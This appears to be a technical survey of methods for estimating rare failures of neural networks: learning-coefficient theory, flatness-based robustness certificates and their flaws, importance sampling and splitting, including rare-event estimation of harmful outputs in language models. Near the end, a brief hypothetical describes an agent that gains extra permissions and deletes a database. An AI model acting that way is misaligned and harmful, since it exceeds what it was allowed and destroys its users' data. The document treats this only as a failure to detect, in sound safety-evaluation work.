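With one parameter and the loss $\tfrac a2\theta^2$, the low-loss interval has width $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon/a}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ for every $a$. The sharpness $a$ affects only the constant $c$. With the loss $\theta^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. In a model where every parameter has its own effect on the output, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks, $\lambda$ is usually much lower because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged.

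To estimate $\lambda$, Lau and colleagues let the weights wander around the trained solution $w^*$ under small noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards $w^*$, and record the average rise in training loss:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

With 60,000 training examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 55. The method reproduced the known values for deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear functions) of up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true values for ordinary networks, so estimates for them are useful mainly for comparison. In an image classifier, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy.

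### What an average error of λ/n says about rare events

The learning coefficient predicts the error of Bayesian learning, which averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its prior probability and its fit to the data. The negative logarithm of the total weighted fit, called the free energy, grows as

$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n.$$

The increase $F_{n+1} - F_n$ is exactly the loss of the Bayesian prediction on the next example. On average, the first term contributes the lowest loss the model can reach, and the second contributes $\lambda(\ln(n+1) - \ln n) \approx \lambda/n$. So the expected excess loss is about $\lambda/n$.

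The result holds for independent examples from one distribution, in the limit of large $n$. The loss must be the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and the prior must not exclude the best weights. The standard form of the theory also requires the loss to be an analytic function of the weights, a strong form of smoothness that the kink in a ReLU neuron violates. $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient for the whole weight space, which is determined by the best minima. Most importantly, the prediction must come from the full Bayesian average, not from one trained network.

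Suppose all these conditions hold, $\lambda$ is 50 and there are a million training examples. The expected excess loss is then $5 \times 10^{-5}$ nats. Suppose also that each input has one correct answer and that a failure means giving it a probability of at most one half. Each failure then adds at least $\ln 2$ nats of loss, so the expected failure rate is at most about $7 \times 10^{-5}$. Lowering this bound to $10^{-6}$ would take 72 million examples, and it would still be a bound on an average over possible training sets, without the 95% confidence that a fresh test provides.

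A low average error cannot rule out failure on an event much rarer than $\lambda/n$. If some kind of input occurs once in a million, it could account for all the excess loss in this example, at 50 nats per occurrence. The model would then give the correct answer a probability of $e^{-50}$ every time. An event with probability $10^{-8}$ has a 99% chance of being absent from the training set, in which case the set contains no information about how the model should handle it.

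### The safety case for the learning coefficient, and its critics

Supporters of the theory mostly want to use it to learn which solution a network has found, not to bound its failure rate. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new conditions. They conclude that standard testing cannot give enough assurance for widely deployed, generally capable systems. The criticism is fair, because results from fresh tests hold only for the distribution they sample.

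Their main theoretical argument concerns a choice between a simple solution that is slightly wrong and a complex one that is right. From the free energy, the Bayesian posterior favours the simple solution as long as

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L},$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the right solution and $\Delta L$ is the extra loss of the wrong one. Rare failures make $\Delta L$ tiny. Suppose the simple solution ignores an exception that matters for one input in a million and costs one nat each time, and that learning the exception adds 10 to $\lambda$. The posterior then prefers to ignore it until there are about 190 million training examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a model could in the same way learn a simplified version of what its developers intended, even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. A fresh test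 would very probably reveal this particular fault within about 3 million samples.

The most obvious objection is that gradient descent does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. Supporters concede this but answer that the theory has been a useful guide in experiments. In one experiment, small networks built like language models first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$ and later moved to a memorizing solution with a higher estimate, in the order the inequality predicts.

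Other tests have been less encouraging. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 small networks on modular addition to see whether changes in free energy predict how long a network takes to go from memorizing to generalizing. Among the 168 networks that made this transition, the relationship was in the expected direction but weak. In a second kind of network, its direction depended on how the experiment detected transitions. In a regression task mentioned in a footnote, a wide network meant to memorize had a lower estimated $\lambda$ than a compact one meant to generalize, so a low value alone is not enough to trust a model.

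Lakkapragada also estimated $\lambda$ for polynomials, where theory gives half the number of coefficients, and got values that were too low. A likely cause is that some coefficients hardly affect the loss. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the term $x^{50}$ never exceeds $10^{-15}$, so the estimator cannot detect even very large changes in its coefficient. A fault that affects only very rare inputs is also hard to detect because it barely changes the average loss. The paper instead attributes the low values to different polynomials agreeing on the limited range of inputs used, but this cannot be right because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

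## Flatness scores that change while the model does not, and certificates built on them

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, but their sharpness can differ enormously. Researchers have tried to correct flatness measures for this and to derive guarantees about nearby inputs from the corrected measures.

### Rescaling two layers

Take a network with a single neuron, $f(x) = v\max(0, wx)$, and one training example with input 1 and label 1. With the loss $\tfrac12(f(1)-1)^2$, every pair of positive weights with $vw = 1$ fits the example perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function. The sharpness at such a minimum is

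$$v^2 + w^2.$$

The sharpness is 2 for $v = w = 1$ and about 10,000 for $w = 100$ and $v = 0.01$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable only up to a sharpness of 20, so it could settle at the first pair but not at the second.

Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of any neuron in a ReLU network by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, likewise leaves the network's function unchanged. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this in 2017 to argue that sharp minima can generalize as well as flat ones. Qiao and Wang point out that low sharpness still restricts the function, even though high sharpness may only reflect how the weights are scaled. In this example, no rescaling brings the sharpness below 2, since $v^2 + w^2 \ge 2vw$. The theorems about stable minima are therefore not affected.

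*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) proposed relative flatness, which corrects for scale by multiplying the curvature in a layer's weights by the squared size of those weights. In the example, the curvature with respect to $w$ is $v^2$, so the product $w^2v^2$ is 1 for every rescaling.

Relative flatness is also directly connected to inputs, because changing a layer's input features by 1% has the same effect as some 1% change in the weight matrix that multiplies them. According to *FAM* (2023), relative flatness at a local minimum exactly describes how well the loss withstands small changes in the features, provided these changes don't alter the correct labels.

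### A certificate from relative flatness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses relative flatness to derive a radius around an input within which no such change can raise the loss by more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$.

They split a classifier into a feature extractor $\phi$, which contains every layer but the last, and a final weight matrix $w$, whose outputs the softmax function turns into class probabilities $\hat y_j$. For the cross-entropy loss on one example, they use a simplified upper bound on Petzka and colleagues' measure:

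$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 \sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j).$$

They call $\kappa$ relative sharpness because a small value means a flat loss. The sum measures the classifier's uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%.

The derivation has three steps. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the features have length at least $r$, moving the input by $\delta$ changes the features by at most a fraction $L\delta/r$ of their length. This is equivalent to changing the final weights by the same fraction. A Taylor expansion in the weights then limits the rise in loss. It has a linear term, which Walter and colleagues drop because the weights are at a minimum, a quadratic term that contains $\kappa$, and a cubic remainder. For $k$ classes, $m$ features and inputs of length at most 1, the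 result is

$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3 L^6}{24r^3}\,km.$$

The certified radius is the largest $\delta$ for which the right side is at most $\epsilon$. Lower relative sharpness increases it, but only up to the limit

$$\delta_{\max} = \frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\epsilon}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This limit is small for real networks. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 512 features, so with ten classes $km$ is 5,120. Suppose the loss may rise by 0.69, enough to take a perfectly confident correct prediction down to a probability of one half. The proof assumes the features have length at most $L$, so $r$ cannot exceed $L$, and the radius is at most about $0.15/L$. If $L$ is 100 and inputs have length up to 1, the radius is at most about 0.0015. Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound as a practically tight guarantee,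 but a more serious problem is that it can be false.

### The missing linear term

At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes for individual examples average to zero, but they usually aren't zero themselves. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this invalidates the certificate, which concerns the loss on one example at a time.

His counterexample has three training points, all with the input $x = 1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The features are the input itself, and the weights are 0 for class 0 and $\ln 2$ for class 1, so the model gives class 1 the probability

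$$\frac{2^x}{1+2^x},$$

which is 2/3 at $x = 1$. No other prediction has a lower average loss on these points. Raising the score of class 1 slightly would lower the loss on each of the two class-1 points at a rate of 1/3 and raise it on the class-0 point at a rate of 2/3, so the average slope is zero.

The loss on a class-1 point is $\ln(1+2^{-x})$. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises it by

$$\ln(1+2^{-0.99}) - \ln(1.5) \approx 0.00232.$$

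If all inputs are between 0.99 and 1, the certificate's other assumptions hold with $L = 1$ and $r = 0.99$. The relative sharpness is 0.214, and Walter and colleagues' expression bounds the rise at 0.000011, but the actual rise is more than 210 times as large. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the expression certifies a radius of 0.030, although a move of 0.0005 already causes a rise above the tolerance.

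The problem is general, though contradictory labels make the example easy to calculate. With the cross-entropy loss and nonzero features, no finite weights minimize the loss on a single data point, because slightly raising the probability of the correct class would always lower it. A linear term therefore always remains, and for small enough weight changes it is larger than any sum of quadratic and cubic terms.

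Opazo also measured the missing term in five networks trained on CIFAR-10. For 2,048 test images, he moved each network's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The table shows medians over the 10,240 network-image pairs, and its last column is for a corrected bound.

| Change in features, relative to their length | Missing linear term ÷ quadratic term | Corrected bound ÷ actual rise |
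|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 106 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 38 |

For changes of up to 0.3%, the actual rise exceeded the quadratic term for every pair. With a tolerance of 0.10, a radius calculated from the quadratic term alone was too large for 24% of pairs.

### The corrected bound

Opazo's correction restores the linear term and replaces $\kappa$ with a simpler quantity. Let $G$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the features, and let $D$ be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Changing the features by a distance $\rho$ then raises the loss by at most

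$$G\rho + \frac{D^2}{8}\rho^2.$$

The second term follows from a limit on variance. The curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance of the class weights in that direction, with classes drawn according to their predicted probabilities. The variance of a quantity with range $D$ is at most $D^2/4$, and the Taylor expansion halves this limit. The resulting bound holds for feature changes of any size and doesn't require the weights to be at a minimum.

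In the three-point example, $G = 0.231$ and $D = 0.693$, so the bound for a move of 0.01 is only 0.03% above the actual rise. For a tolerance of 0.0001, it certifies a radius of 0.00043, about a seventieth of the original radius. The bound also held in all 71,680 measurements on the CIFAR-10 networks. But it covers changes in the features, so getting a radius for images requires dividing the feature radius by a valid Lipschitz constant. For deep networks, the known constants are usually far too large for the resulting radius to be useful.

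The correction also fixes a fault in the cubic term. Multiplying the final weights by a large number leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the classifier more confident. Wherever one class has the highest score, $\kappa$ then falls towards zero and the original radius rises to $\delta_{\max}$, which doesn't depend on the final weights. An input just beside the boundary between two classes would get the same radius as one far from it. Restoring the linear term would not prevent this, since that term vanishes too. The cubic term should grow with the weights, but Walter and colleagues' version doesn't. In Opazo's bound, $D$ grows with the weights, so the certified radius shrinks.

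### Same predictions, different scores

The form of relative sharpness that Walter and colleagues use can also change while the function stays the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes $\lVert w\rVert^2$, and therefore $\kappa$.

In the three-point example, the weights $(0, \ln 2)$ give a relative sharpness of 0.214, $(-0.347, 0.347)$ give 0.107, and $(10, 10.693)$ give 95, although all three pairs compute the same function. With the last pair, the expression allows a rise of 0.0049 for the move from 1 to 0.99, which is more than the actual rise. So whether the certificate is true for that move depends on a constant added to both weights, which has no effect on any prediction.

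This shift does not change the exact measure for the last layer. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights fixes the simplified version, because it gives the smallest value any shift can produce. In five CIFAR-10 networks as trained, the uncorrected value started only 10% to 12% above the corrected one, and weight decay reduced the difference further. Another common convention sets one class's weights to zero, which gives, on average, twice the corrected value.

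Larger shifts matter when developers train with the score. Opazo made pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifting one network in each pair so that its score was 100 times as large. Opazo then trained both networks for one step with the score included in the objective. In all five pairs of full image networks, the two networks then differed by at least 0.99 in some predicted probability. With the corrected score, their predictions stayed practically identical.

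The simplified score can also change when we rescale ReLU neurons separately, although it stays the same when we scale a whole layer by one factor. For example, with two features of size 1 and two weights of size 1, $\lVert w\rVert^2\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ is 4. Multiplying one feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged but raises this product to about 102.

### Certified neighbourhoods and failure rates

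Even a correct certificate covers only the surroundings of the inputs for which someone has computed it. For inputs spread evenly over a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, a million certified neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 cover at most

$$10^6 \times 0.1^{10} = 10^{-4}$$

of the volume. The model could fail everywhere else. In higher dimensions the share is smaller still.

A certificate can still make a fresh test more informative. The tester can count an input as a failure if the model gets it wrong or if its certified radius is below some chosen value. If 3,000 fresh inputs produce no such failure, the tester can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that an attacker who can move inputs by no more than that radius could make the model fail on fewer than one input in a thousand. An ordinary test does not cover attackers, but adding the certificate does not reduce the number of samples needed.

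### Confidently wrong and flat

Walter and colleagues' experiments show why flatness around an input is not evidence that the answer is right. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by repeatedly changing an image in the direction that raises the loss, limiting each pixel's total change to 8/255 of the brightness range. The relative sharpness rose, peaked at the boundary between classes, and then fell almost to zero on the other side, where the network was confident in the wrong class. They call this region the "Uncanny Valley".

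They also flattened the network without retraining it, by multiplying its final weights by 100. Its accuracy under the attack rose from 0% to 93%, the same as on unaltered images. But every adversarial image that had fooled the original network also fooled the flattened one, because multiplying all class scores by 100 does not change which is highest. The attack follows the slope of the loss, which was almost zero in the flattened network, so it missed failures that flattening had not removed. A fresh random test would give the same failure rate before and after flattening.

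Confidence has the same effect on sharpness itself, which is why arbitrarily flat classifiers can fit any labels under the logistic loss. Qiao and Wang's positive result shows how much uncertainty flatness needs in order to restrict the function. For inputs that are single numbers, choose a threshold $\gamma$ and let $q$ be the share of training points whose score is between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. Compared with the squared loss, the limit on the weighted sum of the function's bends then contains the extra factor

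$$\frac{(1+e^{-\gamma})^2}{q\,e^{-\gamma}}.$$

If a tenth of the points have scores between $-1$ and 1 (probabilities between 27% and 73%), the factor is about 51. If every point has a score of 10 in favour of its label (a probability of 99.995%), the factor is about 22,000. The sum also gives weight only to uncertain points, so it places no limit on bends beyond the outermost uncertain points.

In Qiao and Wang's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at the extremely confident solutions, especially with more data. They trained networks of 400 neurons on up to 400 points with noisy labels, where confidence in every label would be a mistake. When labels are clear, a classifier can rightly be confident almost everywhere, and flatness then restricts it very little.

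### Flat oceans

Some weight changes leave the loss unchanged because they don't change the network's outputs on the data. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, studied large regions of weight space where this happens. A flat ocean is a convex region in which all outputs on a given dataset stay constant, exactly or within a small tolerance. Rescaling neurons doesn't usually produce such a region, because it moves the weights along a curve.

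Flat oceans have several sources. If some combination of a layer's input features never occurs in the dataset, the weights that act on it can change by any amount without affecting the model's outputs on that dataset. A neuron's incoming weights can also change in ways that cancel out on every input that makes it fire, as long as the change doesn't make it fire on other inputs. An idle neuron is the extreme case because it fires on no input in the dataset.

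In a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, the median distance the weights could move in a flat ocean before the outputs visibly changed was about 300 times the distance in generic directions. In three such networks, the oceans averaged 4,088 dimensions and contained nearly all the directions in which the Hessian showed zero curvature. Zero curvature in these networks therefore usually meant that a weight change had no effect on the outputs for the 10,000 images analysed. Such directions also enlarge the low-loss volume, which tightens PAC-Bayes bounds.

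Lanzillotta and Hofmann checked how much of this carries over to new data, using networks with 128 neurons per layer. They found the directions in each layer that leave the outputs on 10,000 training images unchanged, at least for small steps, then added 10,000 test images. At the end of training, adding the test images reduced the number of dimensions these directions span by 3.7% to 5.6% in the second hidden layer and 2.1% to 2.9% in the third. When the networks had only just reached 99.9% training accuracy, the reduction in the second layer was 16% to 30%. The first layer had few such directions to begin with, and none remained with a larger set of images.

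Even when 95% of the dimensions are kept, a random direction in the original space almost certainly has some component along the lost ones, so moving along it changes at least some outputs on new images. The effect was easy to see when only 1,000 images were used to find the directions. Outputs on those images stayed practically constant over the first part of the move, while outputs on other images changed immediately. Two networks can therefore agree on every image in the dataset and differ on others.

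An output that stays constant when the weights change along the surviving directions may still be wrong. When the added inputs were pure noise instead of digits, 99.9% of the dimensions in the second layer and 98.9% in the third survived on average, even though no digit is the right answer for noise.

And 10,000 test images would very probably miss a neuron that only one input in a million switches on.

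## Other ways to estimate rare failures with fewer samples

To estimate a failure rate $p$ from far fewer than $1/p$ samples, a tester has to know something about where the failures are. Flatness doesn't provide that, because two equally flat networks can differ on the inputs where failures occur. Rare-event sampling starts from a guess about where failures lie, draws more inputs from there and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Mechanistic estimation calculates the rate from the network's weights.

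### Importance sampling

Let $f$ be the density of the input distribution $D$. In importance sampling, the tester draws $n$ inputs from a different density $\tilde f$, called the proposal, under which failures are more common. Each input gets the weight $w(x) = f(x)/\tilde f(x)$, so a failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,C(M(x_i)).$$

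As long as the proposal can produce every failing input, the estimate is correct on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \int_F \frac{f(x)}{\tilde f(x)}\,\tilde f(x)\,dx = \int_F f(x)\,dx = p.$$

Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac1n\left(\int_F \frac{f(x)^2}{\tilde f(x)}\,dx - p^2\right).$$

The best possible proposal is $f$ restricted to the failure set and divided by $p$. Every sample would then fail and have a weight of exactly $p$, so the variance would be zero. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing $p$, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If a share $r$ of the proposal's samples fail, then

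$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is large when failures are still rare under the proposal. In the second term, $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal changes the probabilities of different failures. It is zero if the proposal makes all failures more likely by the same factor, and can be very large if it gives some of them too little probability.

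Suppose the input is a single number drawn from a standard bell curve, and the network fails when it is above 4.75, which happens about once in a million inputs. If the proposal is the same bell curve centered at 4.75, half of the samples fail, the first term is 1, and the second is about 4.4. Estimating $p$ to within 10% with 95% confidence then takes about 2,100 samples, compared with 384 million for plain random sampling.

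### Splitting

Splitting needs a score $g(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure, and exceeds a threshold $T$ when the network fails. The tester sets levels $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_K = T$ and writes the failure rate as a product:

$$p = \mathbb{P}(g > t_1)\;\mathbb{P}(g > t_2 \mid g > t_1)\cdots\mathbb{P}(g > t_K \mid g > t_{K-1}).$$

A tester can split a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ into six stages with a probability of 1/10 each. The tester draws 3,000 random inputs and keeps the roughly 300 that score above the first level. The tester copies these until there are 3,000 again, then changes each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. A standard acceptance rule ensures that the copies still follow the input distribution above that level. About 300 should then score above the second level, and the tester repeats the procedure with those. The estimate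 of $p$ is the product of the shares that passed each of the six levels.

If the samples within each stage are independent, an observed share has a relative variance (its variance divided by its squared mean) of

$$\frac{1 - 0.1}{0.1 \times 3{,}000} = 0.003.$$

For a product of six independent shares, the relative variance is

$$(1 + 0.003)^6 - 1 \approx 0.018,$$

which is a standard deviation of about 13% of $p$. Splitting achieves this with 18,000 samples, while plain sampling would need about 55 million. Estimating $p$ to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 21,000 samples per stage, or 124,000 in total. For $p = 10^{-9}$, nine stages need 280,000 samples, against 384 billion for plain sampling. The total grows with the square of the number of stages, so it grows only with the square of $\log(1/p)$.

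These totals leave out the score evaluations needed to move the copies. Copies of the same input start out identical, and each step that moves a copy requires another evaluation. If a copy needs 20 steps before it is effectively independent of the others, the six-stage procedure takes about 17 times as many evaluations.

### Failures that the guide misses

Both methods can give an estimate that is far too low without any sign of a problem. In the bell-curve example, suppose the network also fails below $-4$. Those failures have a probability of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, so the true failure rate is about 33 times the rate above 4.75 alone. But a sample from the proposal centred on 4.75 lands below $-4$ with a probability of only about $10^{-18}$, so the tester will see an estimate close to $10^{-6}$ with an apparent error of 10%.

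The estimate is still correct on average because the average includes samples that practically never occur but would have weights above $10^{13}$. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of underestimation is systematic when a proposal covers only one of two failure regions. With high probability, the estimate is near the rate for the covered region, and the error calculated from the samples is small.

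Splitting has the same weakness if the score does not lead towards some of the failures. Suppose the score leads to failures with a total probability of $10^{-6}$, but the network also has an isolated pocket of failures with a probability of $10^{-5}$, surrounded by inputs with ordinary scores. The first 3,000 inputs have a 97% chance of missing the pocket. If the later small steps cannot reach it either, the estimate will be about $10^{-6}$, although the true rate is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. In the other 3% of runs, an input in the pocket survives every stage, and the estimate is typically about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, roughly thirty times too high. The estimates average to the true rate over many runs, but a tester who does only one run will most likely get an estimate about eleven times too low.

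Arief and colleagues observed such errors in a two-dimensional test with two failure regions and known probabilities as low as $10^{-24}$. A version of importance sampling that found only one region gave estimates about 50% too low, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Errors this size hardly matter if one only needs the order of magnitude, but importance sampling could just as well have missed the larger region.

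A plain random test is a useful check. If the true rate is $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$, 100,000 random inputs have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure, and a failure would be surprising if the rate were $10^{-6}$. But to show that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ without assuming that the guide leads to every failure, the tester still needs 3 million random samples without a failure.

### A certified upper bound

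Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE to rule out undetected underestimates. It assumes that the failure set is orthogonally monotone, meaning that any input at least as extreme as a failing one in every coordinate also fails. For example, if a self-driving car crashes when the car in front brakes in a certain way, it must also crash when that car brakes harder at every moment.

The tester first runs the system on a batch of inputs, which can come from an unreliable method. By monotonicity, if an input is safe, all less extreme inputs are safe too, so each safe input certifies a box of inputs as safe. The tester then trains a neural network to separate the failing inputs from the safe ones, and shifts its threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely within the certified boxes. The region it labels dangerous then contains every failure, so the probability of that region is an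 upper bound on $p$.

Importance sampling estimates this probability. Because the classifier is a ReLU network with known weights, an optimization program can search its dangerous region systematically. The program finds the most likely input in the region, excludes the part that input accounts for, and repeats until nothing is left. The sampling distribution places a bell curve on each input it found. This step runs only the classifier, not the system under test. The estimate has at most a chosen probability $\delta$ of being more than a chosen fraction $\epsilon$ below the true failure rate.

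In a simulation of one car following another, with 15 random inputs for the behaviour of the car in front, the classifier's region needed 42 such bell curves. Using the certified boxes without a classifier would have needed 5,644. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash rate was below $10^{-8}$ took about 1,000 simulation runs and 400 seconds. They estimate that plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months.

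A poor classifier loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. But the bound may be very loose in high dimension. The theorem that limits this looseness has a term that shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving that term in 15 dimensions takes about 33,000 times as many samples. The term shrinks slowly because each box certifies very little. If the coordinates are independent, one random safe input is more extreme than another in all 15 coordinates only about once in 33,000 cases.

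The guarantee also depends entirely on monotonicity. Arief and colleagues describe even their driving example as only close to monotone. It's hard to think of coordinates for a photograph in which a more extreme value would always be more dangerous, and it's even harder for text.

### Splitting a language model's partial answers

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random from a probability distribution they calculate. Much recent work studies how often this randomness leads to a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (October 2026) apply a form of splitting to unfinished answers.

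Suppose a model has written the beginnings of 1,000 stories, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look as if they might turn toxic. The method resamples them so that 500 stories continue from the suspicious group and 500 from the harmless one, then divides each group's total weight equally among its members. Each suspicious beginning now weighs 0.00002 and each harmless one 0.00198. The method repeats this at several checkpoints and estimates the probability of a toxic story as the total weight of the stories that end up toxic. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any grouping.

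Poorly chosen groups can make the estimate less precise than plain sampling. A toxic story whose beginning is in the harmless group turns up half as often as under plain sampling, but adds about twice as much to the estimate when it does.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. In the main example, a classifier labelled about one story in 81,000 as toxic. They gave each method 14,336 samples, repeated the procedure 40 times and compared the efficiency with plain sampling:

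| How the method groups unfinished stories | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By their toxicity score so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity score | up to 2.16 |

Using the toxicity score as the guide made the estimate worse, even though the score defines the event. It measures how toxic a story already is, which is little help in predicting how a harmless-looking beginning will continue. The model's activations contained better information about that. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single estimate was about 1.6 times the probability being estimated.

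The reference value for this example came from 1,048,576 plain samples. The reported rate implies about 13 toxic stories among them, so the reference value is uncertain by about 28%. Differences of a few percentage points between the methods' average errors therefore mean little.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate and comparing the results with a reference from 10,000 plain samples. In three categories, the model complied between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time, and the best version of the method came within 14% to 26% of the reference. These events are not rare, and for the two more common categories the estimates varied about as much as plain estimates from 1,024 samples would. The method was clearly steadier than plain sampling only in the 0.25% category.

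Importance sampling can also miss failures when the definition of failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the old samples. Two importance-sampling methods tuned to the original threshold underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because they had steered sampling away from the milder cases. The estimates from splitting stayed within 15% of the reference.

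### Sampling from an altered model

In September, Yang and colleagues used importance sampling with an altered copy of the language model as the proposal. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains small changes to the copy's weights that make the failure more common. It then samples answers from the copy and multiplies each one's contribution to the estimate by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

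This ratio is a product over all tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 50 tokens 1.2 times the probability that the copy does, the answer's weight is about 9,100. To limit this, the training objective penalizes the copy for diverging from the original model at each token. During training, the strength of the penalty depends on how uneven the weights are in the latest samples.

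Training also needs a signal before the event has ever occurred. When the event is a particular token appearing in the answer, Yang and colleagues average that token's log-probability over the positions in the answer, which they can compute even if the token never appears.

The probabilities of these token events can be calculated much more precisely than by counting occurrences. For each ordinary answer, the method adds up the probability that the next token is the target at every position until the target appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that the target appears, and every answer contributes to the estimate even if none contains the target. In 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small, the relative standard error was 0.74% for the rarest events. Counting occurrences would take about $10^{11}$ answers to reach a relative standard error of 10% at a probability of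 $10^{-9}$.

The study covers 319 events, with probabilities down to $10^{-9}$, on GPT-2 Small and Google's 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in the 50-token answers, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. With the training of the copy included, the method was about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling.

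Training the copy is not worthwhile for more common events. The table shows results at the same accuracy for three tokens that must appear in a given order within 10 tokens.

| Tokens, in order | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from the copy | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| a, the, king | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
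| the, was, connect | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |

When the three tokens could appear in any order, the largest saving was only 11-fold, because the copy had to cover all the orders.

Finding a training signal for real failures is much harder. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes a database, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, since the failure cannot happen without it. Rewarding some harmless answers as well does little harm, because the checker will filter them out. But if the signal omits one of the ways to fail, the copy may almost never fail that way, and the weights of the observed samples can still look reassuringly even. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these weights cannot be used to guarantee that the copy covers failures nobody has observed.

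### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, applies splitting to a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The inputs are random sequences of tokens, and the rare event is a chosen token becoming the network's top prediction. The score is that token's output value minus the highest output value among the other tokens. Unlike text, activations can change in small steps, so splitting is easier to apply to them.

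The experiments use one-, two- and four-layer transformers and target tokens whose probabilities are between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The reference probabilities come from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) plain samples for each of eight input distributions. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ is expected to appear only about four times in that many samples, so the standard error is about 48% of its probability.

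The benchmark and the competing methods come from work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. Their importance sampling over input tokens often found no input that produced the rarest targets, so it returned an estimate of zero. They also introduced activation extrapolation, one version of which splits each observed activation into a part along the direction that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand observed activations yield a million artificial ones, some of which produce the target even though none of the observed ones did. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they usually aren't, and it overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events in the July study.

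A fair comparison needs a loss that stays finite for an estimate of zero and makes honest reporting the best strategy. The study proposes

$$\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. With $\alpha = 2$ it costs nearly five times as much.

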